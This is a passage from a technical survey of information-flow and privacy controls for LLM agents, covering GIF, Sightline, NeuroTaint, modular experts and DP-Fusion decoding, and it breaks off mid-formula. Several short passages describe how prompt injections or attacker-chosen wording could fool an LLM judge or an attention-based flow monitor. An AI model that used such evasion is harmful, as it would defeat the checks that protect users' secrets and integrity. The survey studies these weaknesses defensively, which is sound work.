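GIF needs a model's weights to compute derivatives, and providers of closed models don't release them. A designer can instead give the context and output to a small open model and compute the scores there. Štorek and colleagues used Qwen 3 0.6B as a surrogate for AgentDojo runs by Qwen 3 32B and by GPT-OSS 120B, which is 200 times larger than the surrogate. Using the surrogate instead of the original model changed the measures of detection quality by at most 0.9 percentage points.

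Zhong and colleagues had seen something similar with attention. Attention scores from OPT-125m, which has only 125 million parameters, largely separated relevant from irrelevant data in runs by GPT-4o and Claude. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It compares models by the distances between their next-token distributions in different contexts and argues that they share much of this structure.

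The theorem does not carry over to the larger model, because it bounds how the surrogate's own predictions respond to noise, and the larger model could respond differently. The test also covered only prompt injections, where the influential text is often a conspicuous instruction. It did not examine whether a small model would find the faint influence of a PIN that a larger model is avoiding.

### A language model as the declassifier

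A release with a high score may still be acceptable, since the user may want the agent to use the private data. Štorek and colleagues use a language model to decide whether to allow each proposed action. GIF selects the one, two or three spans of untrusted or private data that most influenced the action and highlights them in a short extract of the context. The language model receives this extract, the user's task and the action, and outputs "allow" or "deny".

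This worked 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as showing the same model the full run, depending on the model and the measure. With one span, it used about a third as many tokens on the two prompt-injection benchmarks and about three quarters as many on AgentDAM. It helped weaker judges most. With three spans, Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 reading full runs on AgentDojo and MSB, at less than one eightieth of the cost.

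None of this gives a formal guarantee, and *GIF* leaves a formal account of declassification to future work. The judge doesn't see spans that GIF fails to select, such as a diagnosis that affected the email only through the trace. In a prompt-injection case, the attacker wrote the highlighted text, which could contain instructions aimed at the judge. The judge also sees only one run, like the other judges.

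The theorem doesn't constrain the verdict either. The judge may allow an action whatever its score, and the design doesn't specify which facts about the patient an allowed email can disclose.

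## Sightline: tracking flow through attention

GIF measures the effect of tiny changes to an input, so it can give a score near zero to an input that determines the answer. Sightline, from November 2026, uses the model's attention weights instead. Xu and colleagues designed it for ordinary programs that call language models. Such a program fills placeholders in a prompt template with values, such as a question or a patient's record, before it calls the model. Given the finished prompt and the model's output, Sightline decides which placeholders' values reached the output. A system like Fides could then join only the labels of those placeholders, instead of the labels of everything in the prompt.

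Sightline has a known rate of wrongly dropping labels, for example 1%. That rate is an average over many programs, so it doesn't establish noninterference for any particular secret.

### What counts as reaching the output

A placeholder reaches the output if the output visibly reflects its content. The output might copy, translate or summarise the content, or the content might determine a decision, a number or the format. A placeholder that the model ignores or can't use doesn't reach the output.

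GIF measures local sensitivity, which is different from whether information reaches the output. Suppose an employer asks whether a patient will be fit for work, and the assistant reads the diagnosis and answers "no" with near certainty. The diagnosis reached the output because it determined the answer. But a tiny change to the embedding of "diabetes" leaves "no" almost as certain as before, so the local sensitivity is close to zero.

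Reach also differs from interference because it depends on an influence that someone can see in a single run. In experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a model listed "random" even numbers, and a PIN changed their probabilities enough for an attacker to recover the PIN. Someone reading one of those lists would say the PIN hadn't reached it. By this definition, Sightline would be right to drop the PIN's secret label, and the list could be released.

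### The routing bound

In a transformer, only attention moves information from one position to another. Xu and colleagues use this fact to bound how much a secret can affect later positions.

Take a single attention head and a fixed later position. Write aᵢ for its attention weight on position i and vᵢ for the value there, so that the head's output is

o = W_O Σ aᵢvᵢ,

where W_O is a matrix of weights. The diagnosis is at position s, with activation x. Its value is v_s = W_V x and its key is k_s = W_K x. The attention weights are the softmax of the match scores q·kᵢ/√d, where q is the later position's query and d is its length. A small change dx to the diagnosis's activation can affect o in two ways:

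1. **Through the value.** v_s changes by W_V dx. The head multiplies this by a_s, so o changes by a_s W_O W_V dx.
2. **Through the key.** The match score for position s changes by ε = qᵀW_K dx/√d. Softmax then raises a_s by a_s(1 − a_s)ε and lowers every other weight aᵢ by aᵢa_sε. Together these changes move the weighted average of the values by a_s(v_s − v̄)ε, where v̄ is the average before the change.

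The total is

do = a_s W_O [W_V + (v_s − v̄) qᵀW_K/√d] dx.

Both terms contain a_s, so to first order the effect is at most a_s · c · ‖dx‖, where c depends on the weight matrices, the query and the values. If a_s is 0.001 and c is 5, changing the diagnosis's activation by 0.1 changes the head's output by at most about 0.0005.

To cover many layers, the bound gives the secret's position a taint of 1 and every other position a taint of 0. Each layer then updates the taint of position j:

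new taint of j = Λ · (old taint of j) + ρ Σ (attention weight from j to i) · c · (old taint of i),

where the sum runs over all heads and all earlier positions i. The constants Λ and ρ limit how much the rest of the layer can amplify a change. After the last layer, a position's taint is an upper limit on how strongly its activation responds to small changes in the secret's embedding. Xu and colleagues proved this in Lean and combined it with GIF's theorem, so the same taint also limits the information that very small noise can carry to the next token.

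The procedure resembles taint tracking in a program, but an ordinary tracker copies a whole label to every value that depends on a labeled one, while here the taint is a number scaled by each attention weight. If no chain of attention leads from the diagnosis to the email, the taint is exactly zero. That rarely happens, because softmax makes every weight positive. Some layers set attention beyond a fixed distance to zero, but information can still cross that distance in several steps.

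Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which give information another route between positions. These layers carry a running memory from each position to the next, and a token can erase earlier content from it. The token then affects later positions even if none of its own content enters the memory, much like an implicit flow in a program.

### Attention without use, and use without attention

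A head can attend strongly to an input that has no effect on the output. In the simplest case, W_O W_V is zero, so the head adds nothing, whatever it attends to. One head can also cancel what another adds. Suppose head A puts weight 0.6 on the diagnosis and 0.4 on the requested dates, and writes 0.6D + 0.4R into the activation. Head C attends only to the diagnosis and writes −0.6D. The sum is 0.4R, so only the dates matter, although both heads attend more to the diagnosis.

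Problems with using attention as an explanation have been known since 2019. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Jain and Wallace produced identical predictions with very different attention patterns. Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes ruined the output.

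The opposite case is more dangerous for a secret. Suppose a head chooses between the diagnosis and a neutral position with a match score of 0. The diagnosis scores +20 if it is diabetes and −20 if it is asthma. For a patient with diabetes, the head's attention weight on the diagnosis is almost 1, and the email asks for four weeks. For a patient with asthma, the weight is about 0.000000002, and the neutral position's value makes the email ask for two. The diagnosis decides the email in both cases, but the asthma run shows almost no attention to it. The `weeks` program has the same problem, because the run that skips the assignment leaves no trace of the leak.

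The routing bound still holds here, because a tiny change to the word "asthma" would have almost no effect. Nothing in a transformer's design rules out such an extreme case, but Xu and colleagues didn't find one in their data. Every one of the 11,746 true flows in Qwen3-8B got at least 1% of the attention of 11 or more heads.

### A confident answer

Derivatives fail in a similar way when the model is sure of its answer. Let a secret s be +1 or −1, and let the score for "yes" exceed the score for "no" by 10s. If s = 1, then

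P(yes) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.99995.

With only two possible answers, the Fisher signal for the score gap is p(1 − p) ≈ 0.000045. The gap changes by 10 for each unit of s, so the signal for s is 10² times larger, but still only 0.0045. With a noise variance of 0.01, GIF would give about 0.00003 bits.

Now suppose both values of s are equally likely. The answer is "yes" half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Once s is known, the less likely answer appears only about once in 22,000 runs, which leaves an entropy of 0.0007 bits. The mutual information is therefore

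I(s; answer) = 1 − 0.0007 = 0.9993 bits,

about 30,000 times the local score. An employer who sees the answer knows s almost for certain.

This doesn't contradict GIF's theorem, which covers only tiny changes to s. The score gap in this example is linear, so the effect doesn't require an unusual network. The derivative of the log-probability contains the factor 1 − p, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain. Lowering the sampling temperature shrinks it further and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Confident answers are also common. In one in five of Qwen3-8B's outputs, the alternatives to each output token had a combined probability of less than 1% on average.

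One fix is to measure the average slope between two inputs. As s goes from −1 to 1, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.00005 to 0.99995, an average slope of 0.5 per unit, compared with a derivative of 0.00045 at s = 1. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies such slopes to each operation in the network and combines them backwards from a fixed response. The result depends on the chosen comparison input, as it does in any test that uses a pair of contexts.

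### Two copies of the diagnosis

Another common method removes an input and measures how much less likely the recorded output becomes. This works on the confident answer, because without s the model would no longer give "yes" a high probability, but it fails if the secret appears twice.

Suppose the diagnosis is in both the patient's record and a referral letter, and the model asks for four weeks if it finds "diabetes" anywhere:

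| Record | Referral letter | Weeks requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| kept | kept | 4 |
| removed | kept | 4 |
| kept | removed | 4 |
| removed | removed | 2 |

Removing either copy alone has no effect, so testing one input at a time makes both documents appear irrelevant. A system that relied on this result would drop both secret labels and send an email that depends on the diagnosis.

Shapley values avoid the zero by averaging an input's contribution over many combinations of the others. *TracLLM* (2025) estimates them by adding the texts one at a time in a random order, then repeating with new random orders. Whichever copy comes first gets credit for the whole change from two weeks to four, so each of the two copies gets half on average. With ten copies, each would get a tenth, which might fall below a detection threshold. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*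 (2026) tests attribution methods for this kind of fragmented credit.

A paired test has the same weakness if the auditor changes only one copy. The auditor has to replace "diabetes" with "asthma" in both the record and the letter.

### From attention to a decision

Sightline doesn't compute the routing bound. It uses attention as evidence and learns from examples which attention matters:

1. It runs the model once on the recorded prompt and output.
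2. For each head and placeholder, it records the average and the highest attention from the positions that predict the output. It also records the placeholder's share of the head's attention to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per placeholder.
3. A logistic regression, trained on labeled calls, turns these numbers into a score.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, the placeholder keeps its label.

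The regression can give some heads negative weights, so more attention from those heads lowers the score. Negative weights are necessary in the example with heads A and C because any score that only rises with attention would rank the diagnosis at or above the dates. But with negative weights, the routing bound no longer supports the decision, so the only remaining guarantee is statistical.

Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on prompts from open-source programs in 2,103 repository families, where a family is a repository and its copies. None of these programs appeared in the training data. A language model filled the prompts' placeholders with plausible values, because the real values exist only when the programs run. Three other language models judged which placeholders reached each output, and their majority verdict served as the reference. The tests covered four models, Qwen3-8B, Granite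 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and the hybrid Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, and produced 19,672 placeholder-output pairs.

The table shows the range across the four models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for placeholders that reach the output and those that don't. Keeping every label scores about 47%. The two middle columns give AUROC for the cases where removal and derivatives should fail. The last column is the share of unnecessary labels that each method drops when it is allowed to miss 1% of true flows.

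| Method | Macro-F1 | AUROC, two extra copies | AUROC, most confident fifth | Unnecessary labels dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sightline | 81–87% | 0.99–1.00 | 0.91–0.96 | 43.9–65.6% |
| Replacing the value | 79–81% | 0.88–0.92 | 0.87–0.90 | 15.0–22.2% |
| Removing the value | 75–79% | 0.54–0.69 | 0.84–0.89 | 13.2–18.9% |
| RTBAS | 73–74% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.83–0.89 | 14.7–29.4% |
| GIF, summed over 32 tokens | 60–68% | 0.63–0.74 | 0.63–0.75 | 0.6–12.1% |

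The failures appear where the theory predicts them. Removal had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97 before the extra copies were added. Training labels alone don't explain Sightline's lead. When Xu and colleagues gave all seven competing methods the same labels and some basic facts about each call, the methods still scored 3 to 24 points lower than Sightline.

The reference verdicts come from language models, so the researchers also planted unique names and numbers in some prompts. If a planted value appears in the output, it must have come from the prompt. Sightline caught all 476 such cases. These are the easiest flows to detect, though, and the test doesn't show whether Sightline would catch a diagnosis that changes only the tone of an email.

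Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, and GIF takes 7 to 14 times as long. When the original model is closed, a small open model can process the recorded text instead. Its accuracy was within about four points of the original model's on its own calls. As with GIF's surrogates, the attention bound then applies to the small model, not the one that wrote the output.

### What a 1% miss rate means

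Sightline sets its threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a decision with a known average error rate. It needs calibration data from n repository families:

1. From each family, draw one call site at random and one true flow from that site, and compute its score.
2. Let k be 0.01 × (n + 1), rounded down.
3. Use the k-th lowest of these scores as the threshold.

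With 1,000 families, k is 10. If a new family resembles the old ones, a true flow from it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,001 scores, so the chance that it scores below the tenth-lowest calibration score is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%. With fewer than 99 families, k is 0 and Sightline can't drop any labels.

This works for any score, but a poor one removes few labels because some true flows score so low that the threshold has to be even lower. That is why GIF removed as little as 0.6% of the unnecessary labels. Sightline's results held up fairly well when it was calibrated on data from a different collection of programs. It removed 43.8% to 60.1% of the unnecessary labels and still missed about 1% of true flows.

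The rate is an average over call sites, so if questions about health made up 0.5% of them, Sightline could miss every true flow at those sites and still keep to 1% overall. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that a method with such a guarantee can fail on nearly all later cases after an unlucky draw of calibration data.

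Uneven errors occur in practice. When an analysis of Qwen3-8B allowed 5% of true flows to be missed, Sightline missed 10.1% in the most confident fifth of outputs, and GIF missed 27.4%. Calibrating each fifth separately with a 1% limit fixed this, and Sightline still removed 42.5% to 61.0% of the unnecessary labels. Separate calibration could also work for health questions, given enough labeled examples, but it can't be extended to a single patient. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that exact guarantees for an individual are impossible without assumptions about how the data arise.

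The guarantee also lapses when an attacker chooses the inputs, because those inputs need not resemble the calibration data. In a test on AgentDojo, Sightline was calibrated on other attack runs from the benchmark. It removed half the label creep for a Qwen3-8B agent, and none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got past a Fides-style integrity policy. But those injections were written to fool the agent, not Sightline. An attacker who knew about Sightline could search for wording that influences the output while drawing little attention from the heads that the regression relies on.

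A miss is also worse in Sightline than in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, which regenerates the answer without the dropped documents. Sightline removes labels from an output that the model wrote with the diagnosis in its context. A designer could combine the two by having Sightline choose the inputs and the model write again from only those, though the choice itself could still reveal something about the secret.

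### Calls with a hidden trace

Xu and colleagues turned thinking off in all their tests, so the miss rates don't cover calls in which the model reasons before it answers. There are two reasons to expect worse results on such calls.

Sightline records only direct attention from the output to the placeholder. On Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, this direct route accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing a placeholder. After a long reasoning trace, the answer may attend mostly to the trace. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes this problem in models that reason about images, where methods that follow only one or a few steps attribute most of the answer to the reasoning and little to the original evidence. *RIFT* (2026) follows attention through every layer instead. When a token was replaced with a random one, RIFT's scores predicted the effect 77% to 96% as well as a second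 random replacement did.

The routing bound includes indirect routes through the activations at the trace's positions. But like GIF, it treats the trace's words as fixed, so it leaves out the diagnosis's influence on which words the model wrote.

A system could instead decide first which inputs reached the trace, and then whether the trace reached the answer. The diagnosis's label would pass to the answer only if the diagnosis reached the trace and the trace reached the answer. If each step missed 1% of flows, the two together could miss up to 2%. Over a chain of 20 calls, each with an independent 1% chance of a miss, the chance of losing the label would be about 18%. The two-step method requires access to the trace, so a customer who runs a small open model on the visible text of a closed one couldn't use it.

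### Judging flow from the text

Other methods compare a model's inputs and outputs as text, without examining its internals. Two of Sightline's designers had worked on one of these in March 2026. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines 24 labels for what happens to a placeholder's content, which GPT-5.2 applied to 9,083 placeholder-output pairs. Some labels, such as "translation" and "binary decision", are for content that survives. Four are for content that doesn't get through because the model ignored it, lacked context, lacked a capability or refused. These four covered 15.4% of the pairs. On a sample of 200, GPT-5.2's labels agreed well with those of two human annotators (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

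The researchers then used the labels to find programs in which an attacker's text could pass through a model and reach a dangerous operation, such as running code. They first discarded any placeholder with only "blocked" labels. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether the program passed the model's output to the dangerous operation. This method had an F1 of 0.923 on 353 cases, compared with 0.779 for Claude Opus 4.6 given only the code and text, and 0.475 for assuming that everything flows.

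The first step discarded 41 cases, two of which were true flows. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen "ignored" for a placeholder that influenced the output indirectly, for example a system prompt that affected the style of the generated code. That is about 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. Treating a refusal as blocked is also risky for secrets, because the secret can affect whether a model refuses, as it did in Otroshi Shahreza's mental-health test.

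NeuroTaint, from April 2026, applies text comparison to whole agent runs. Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, designed it as an audit that takes place after the run, so it can report a leak but can't prevent one. It keeps a graph of where each piece of data came from, including data that the agent stored in one session and retrieved in another. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, it looks for signs of the source in this order:

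1. an exact copy of a marker that NeuroTaint attached to the source
2. a long sequence of shared characters
3. a similar meaning, measured with sentence embeddings
4. a similar meaning in one part of a long source.

If it finds none, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have taken the action if neutral text had replaced the source. This last check can detect implicit flows, such as the choice between form A and form B. Like noninterference, it compares two contexts, but the language model only predicts what the agent would have done in the second.

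Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half of them with a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows, including 37 of the 40 implicit ones, and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.928. The false alarms included all 14 scenarios in which the action merely shared a topic with the source. NeuroTaint could likewise flag a harmless email about sick leave because the patient's record is also about her health. The set-up also used a stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control" policies, 0.95 instead of 0.60. If those policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, there were few false alarms partly because the threshold was set using knowledge of which scenarios had no flow.

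Fides had an F1 of only 0.522 on the same benchmark, with 106 false alarms and 92 missed flows. The false alarms are expected, since Fides is built to block anything that might depend on untrusted data. The misses are harder to explain, because within one conversation a plain join of labels can't miss a flow from a source that has the right label. The Fides baseline flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses, and it lost its labels when a session ended. Leaving out those four frameworks raises its F1 only to 0.58. The benchmark therefore measures how well this version of Fides recognises flows after the fact, not how well it stops them.

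## Modular models and differentially private decoding

GIF and Sightline estimate how much a secret in the model's context affected its output. A designer can also get a guarantee without tracing anything inside the network. One way is to switch off every part of the model that learned from the secret. Another is to let the model read the secret but limit how much the secret can change the output probabilities.

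### One expert per data domain

Tiwari and colleagues, who defined noninterference for training data, also built a model to satisfy it. In one of their examples, a company wants its coding assistant to learn from all of its repositories, although each engineer may read only some of them. The model works like this:

1. The company divides its training data into security domains, for example one per repository.
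2. It freezes a model trained on public data and trains a small add-on, called an expert, on each domain separately.
3. When an engineer sends a request, a gate picks the most relevant experts (three by default) from the domains that the engineer may access.
4. Each chosen expert predicts the next token, and the system averages the predictions, giving more weight to experts that predicted the earlier text well.

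Separate experts don't prevent leaks by themselves. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, a gating network trained on all the data chooses which experts to run. Its choices could reveal something about a forbidden repository even if that repository's expert never runs. Tiwari and colleagues therefore designed gates that rank only the accessible domains.

One of their three gates doesn't quite meet their definition. To speed up the search, it sorts similar domains into clusters in advance, using data from every domain. A change in a forbidden repository could move an accessible one into a different cluster, and the engineer would then get different experts. The gate recomputes each cluster's centre from accessible domains alone, but this doesn't undo the sorting. The other two gates don't have this problem.

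With either of those, the guarantee is exact. Two training sets that agree on the accessible domains give the same output distribution, including where the model stops writing. LLMbda's theorem gives a weaker guarantee about stopping because it does not rule out leaks through unfinished runs.

The modular model loses some accuracy in exchange. On text from 50 Reddit forums, fine-tuning a single GPT-2 model on all of it lowered perplexity by 48%, but that model leaks across domains. The modular version lowered perplexity by 38% when the user could access all 50 forums and by 11.5% when the user could access only one. It added at most 1.9% to the response time, though only because three processors ran the three experts in parallel. Merging the experts into one removes the extra computation, but it lowered perplexity by only 29%.

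Tiwari and colleagues also propose a graded version, ε-noninterference. For every set O of outputs, and any two training sets that agree on the accessible domains, the probabilities P(O) and P′(O) must satisfy

e^(−ε) ≤ P(O) / P′(O) ≤ e^ε.

With ε = 0, the distributions are equal and the strict definition returns. They left methods for larger values to future work.

### Later modular models

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, apply the idea to current mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small networks, called experts. They freeze the original model and add private experts to two late layers. A trusted setting outside the prompt determines whether a request may use the private experts. If it may not, the software sets their routing scores to minus infinity before the model chooses its experts, so no wording in the prompt can select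 them.

In 64 attack scenarios, no private expert ran during any of the 96 denied requests. A conventional adapter behind a similar switch ran 1,225 times when it should have been off. Training never changed the public weights, so the response to a denied request can't depend on the private training data, as Tiwari and colleagues require. Huang and Singh caution that the public model may have the same ability anyway. The private experts raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72.0% on one tool-use test and made almost no difference on another.

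Other recent designs are only approximate. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train removable modules for sensitive subjects such as virology. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, and with a set probability (0.5 in the main experiments) it also updates the shared core. Removing the module therefore leaves some of the text's influence behind.

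Removing a module can still have an effect similar to never training on its topic. In a test on children's stories, a model with one topic's module removed was as good at that topic as an ordinary model is after 61% of its training. The figure for a model never trained on the topic was 65%, because most of what a model needs to predict a story isn't specific to the topic.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) presents LOCKET, in which a trained network reads a token representing the user's access key and activates exactly one adapter. Access then depends on what the network has learned, so activating the wrong adapter would be a breach. *PermDoRA* (2026) studies combinations of adapters for different subjects. Its test of whether the subjects remain distinguishable gave an AUC of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and it concludes that combining modules gives no strong privacy guarantee.

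*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that strict separation is impractical because restricted knowledge and general ability are nearly impossible to divide cleanly. Its method adjusts the model's activations instead.

### Secrets in the context

Exclusion protects a secret only if no active part of the system was computed from it. Switching off an expert trained on diabetes records does not protect a patient whose diagnosis is in the prompt, because every active expert still receives the prompt. If the gate also takes the prompt as input, the choice of experts depends on the diagnosis too. To exclude a secret in the context, the system has to leave it out of the model call, as Fides does with variables or by regenerating the answer from selected inputs.

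A saved reasoning trace can also reintroduce information from an expert that the system has turned off. Suppose a doctor is allowed to use an expert trained on the clinic's records, and the model writes a trace with that expert active. If a receptionist without access continues the conversation, the system turns the expert off, but the trace is still in the context. Huang and Singh tag the model's cache with the access policy that produced it and don't reuse it under another policy. Stored traces need the same tags and the same limit on reuse.

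### Differential privacy for tokens in the context

For a request that needs the diagnosis, leaving it out isn't an option. Differential privacy limits its effect instead. As before, c and c′ are contexts that differ only in the secret tokens. A system is (ε, δ)-differentially private for those tokens if

for all c ≈ c′ and every set O of outputs, P(O | c) ≤ e^ε · P(O | c′) + δ.

δ is a small amount by which P(O | c) may exceed the ratio bound. If ε and δ are both 0, then P(O | c) is at most P(O | c′). The definition also holds with the contexts exchanged, so the two probabilities are equal. In this case, differential privacy is the same as probabilistic noninterference.

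In the earlier example, the assistant answers "yes" with probability 0.62 for diabetes and 0.60 for asthma. The ratios are 0.62/0.60 for "yes" and 0.40/0.38 for "no". The larger ratio is 1.053, and its natural logarithm is 0.051, so a single answer satisfies the definition with ε = 0.051 and δ = 0. An employer who initially considers the two diagnoses equally likely can be at most 51.3% sure of either after one answer.

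Real contexts have a much larger effect than this. *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (Flemings, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect directly by computing the log-ratio of each output token's probability with and without a piece of the context, then adding up the absolute values over the response. The total estimates the leak for that response but does not bound the leak for other responses.

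For Llama 3 8B, removing the whole context gave an average total of 37 for medical questions and 65 for news summaries. Responses had at most 50 tokens, so these totals average at least 0.7 and 1.3 per token. Removing a single word should usually matter less than removing a whole document. The first ten tokens of a response depended most on the context, and larger models generally depended on it less.

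### DP-Fusion

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, turn this kind of comparison into a method that enforces a limit while the model writes. Their main application is paraphrasing documents that contain private data. For a single group of secret tokens, the method works as follows:

1. A person or a program marks the secret tokens.
2. Before each new token, the model runs twice. The private run reads the whole document. The public run reads a copy with a placeholder for every secret token. Both runs also read the output so far.
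3. The system mixes the two predictions: λ × private + (1 − λ) × public.
4. It picks the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the public prediction.
5. It samples a token from the mixture and repeats.

The distance is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which for distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = log Σ P(y)² / Q(y).

The method computes the divergence in both directions and uses the larger value. Since this value never falls as λ rises, a simple search finds the largest allowed λ.

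Suppose the model outputs "yes" with probability 0.60 in the public run and 0.90 in the private run. With a limit of 0.01, λ can be at most about 0.16, and at that maximum the mixture outputs "yes" with probability 0.65. Raising the limit to 0.10 raises the maximum λ to about 0.47 and the probability of "yes" to 0.74.

A document can also have several groups of secrets, such as names, dates and codes, each with its own limit. The system then does one private run per group and averages the mixtures. Writing 2β for a group's limit, m for the number of groups and T for the number of output tokens, Thareja and colleagues state the guarantee for each group as

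ε = T · log((m − 1 + e^(4β)) / m) + log(1/δ).

For one group, this is 4βT + log(1/δ). With the limit at 0.01, 900 tokens and δ = 0.001, it comes to 18 + 6.9, or about 25.

This guarantee compares a document that contains the diagnosis with the same document without it. Noninterference compares two versions of the document with different diagnoses, and a standard inequality for Rényi divergence gives an ε of about 48 for that comparison. The two diagnoses must also have the same number of tokens, because the placeholders in the public run reveal the length.

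The main test used Qwen 2.5 7B and 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which people had marked the private details. An attacker saw the paraphrase and the rest of the document and had to pick the missing details from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Perplexity here measures how well each method predicts the original document. DP-Prompt, an earlier method, limits the range of all token scores and then samples from them.

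| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase the full document | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Remove the private details, then paraphrase | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 1.459 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.10 | 1.426 | 29.3% |
| DP-Prompt, most private usable setting | 8.44 | 28.7% |

DP-Fusion produces far better text than DP-Prompt at a similar attack rate, but its results barely differ from those of removing the details. Even at the looser limit, it closes only about 8% of the perplexity gap created by removal. A model judge asked which paraphrase kept more of the original information chose DP-Fusion over removal 45% of the time at the strict limit and 56% at the looser one.

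The formal guarantee is also much weaker than the attack results suggest. The reported values of ε range from 16 to 66, and an ε of 16 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to about nine million. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee low attack rates, and the measured rates are evidence only about the particular attacks tested.

The gap between theory and experiment was even larger on medical case reports, where over half the text was private. With a limit of 10, the paraphrases scored 0.83 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.84 for unprotected paraphrases, and attack success fell from 69.1% to 17.4%. But at that limit, every token adds 20 to ε, so the theorem guarantees almost no privacy. The attacks were also weak on this data, doing worse than guessing against every method except the unprotected paraphrase.

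The extra runs add computation. Decoding takes two runs per token for one group and m + 1 for m groups, though the runs can happen in parallel.

The method can also protect integrity if the designer marks an untrusted web page instead of a secret. In a test with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 51.2% of the time without protection, 12.8% of the time at a limit of 10, and never at limits up to 1.0.

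### The cost of a long trace

Every token that depends on the secret adds to ε, and reasoning traces are long. Suppose a reader sees a 2,000-token trace, and every token has the same gap as the yes-or-no answer, with a largest log-ratio of 0.051. Basic composition adds up the worst cases:

2,000 × 0.0513 ≈ 103.

This assumes that every token points to the same diagnosis as strongly as it can. In fact some tokens would point to diabetes and others to asthma, and much of the evidence would cancel. The advanced composition theorem takes this into account in exchange for a small δ. For k tokens that each satisfy ε,

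total = ε √(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With δ = 0.00001, the two terms are 11.0 and 5.4, for a total of about 16.

An ε of 16.4 is far better than 103 but still gives the patient no useful guarantee. It allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 13 million, so an employer who starts out 50% sure could end up 99.99999% sure. To bring the total down to 1, each token's ε would have to be about 0.0045. The assistant could then say "yes" with probability 0.60 for one diagnosis and 0.6018 for the other, but 0.62 for the other would exceed the limit.

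The guarantee is weak partly because of the accounting. If the tokens were independent and had exactly these probabilities, the log-ratios over the whole trace would typically total 1.7, give or take 1.8. An exact calculation for this case gives an ε of about 9 at the same δ. But the leak is also large. A reader who knew the probabilities could tell the two diagnoses apart 82% of the time from the whole trace, compared with 51% from one token.

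Measuring the average leak instead of the worst case gives more useful numbers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) limits the mutual information each token can leak about secrets in fine-tuning data. After a million tokens, its bound limits an attacker to 51.08% accuracy in telling whether a record was in the data, and the model retains at least 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning. PMixED, the method that DP-Fusion adapts, retained at most 3% of the benefit at that length under a matching bound.

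For the 2,000-token trace, adding up mutual information gives an upper bound of 92% on how often the employer can be right, much closer to the true 82%. But mutual information is an average over secrets and outputs, so a few patients could lose all their privacy while the average stays low.

### When a hidden trace counts

If the application releases only the answer, what the public run reads determines whether only the answer's tokens should count towards ε.

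Suppose the model generates its trace without DP-Fusion and uses DP-Fusion only for the answer. If the trace contains "she has diabetes, ask for four weeks", both runs have it in their context and predict "four" with nearly the same probability. The measured privacy loss is close to zero even though the answer depends on the diagnosis, as with GIF's scores when the trace stays fixed.

A designer can correct this in two ways. The first is to generate the trace with DP-Fusion as well and count all of its tokens toward the privacy bound. This bound also holds for the answer alone, but it includes the privacy loss from 2,000 trace tokens that nobody outside the system reads.

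The other way is to treat the whole trace as secret and remove it from the public run. The prediction for each answer token then differs by no more than the limit from one that doesn't depend on the diagnosis, whatever the trace contains. Only the answer's tokens count toward the total leakage, so with a 20-token answer and a limit of 0.01 per token, an observer could tell whether the context contained the diagnosis at most 62% of the time, and could tell diabetes from asthma at most 74% of the time. The public run can have its own trace, as long as the model writes it from the public context alone.

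The model can then reason about the diagnosis at any length, but the reasoning hardly affects the answer. If the reasoning correctly puts the probability of "yes" at 0.90 and the public run puts it at 0.60, the employer still gets "yes" only 65% of the time. This calculation assumes that the employer can't see the trace's length or the delay it causes.

### One text among many

InvisibleInk reduces the cost by spreading the influence over several texts. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, designed it to write synthetic documents that resemble a private collection, such as hospital discharge summaries. For each new token, the model runs once without any private text and once with each of B private texts. The system then does the following:

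1. For every vocabulary item, it subtracts the public score from each private score. The difference shows what that text adds to the model's general knowledge of language.
2. It clips each difference to lie between −C and C.
3. It averages the clipped differences over the B texts and adds the result to the public scores.
4. It samples from the most likely tokens at temperature τ, choosing the list of candidates from the public scores alone.

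One text can change any score by at most C/B. Over T tokens, the cost for a whole text is

ρ = TC² / (2B²τ²),

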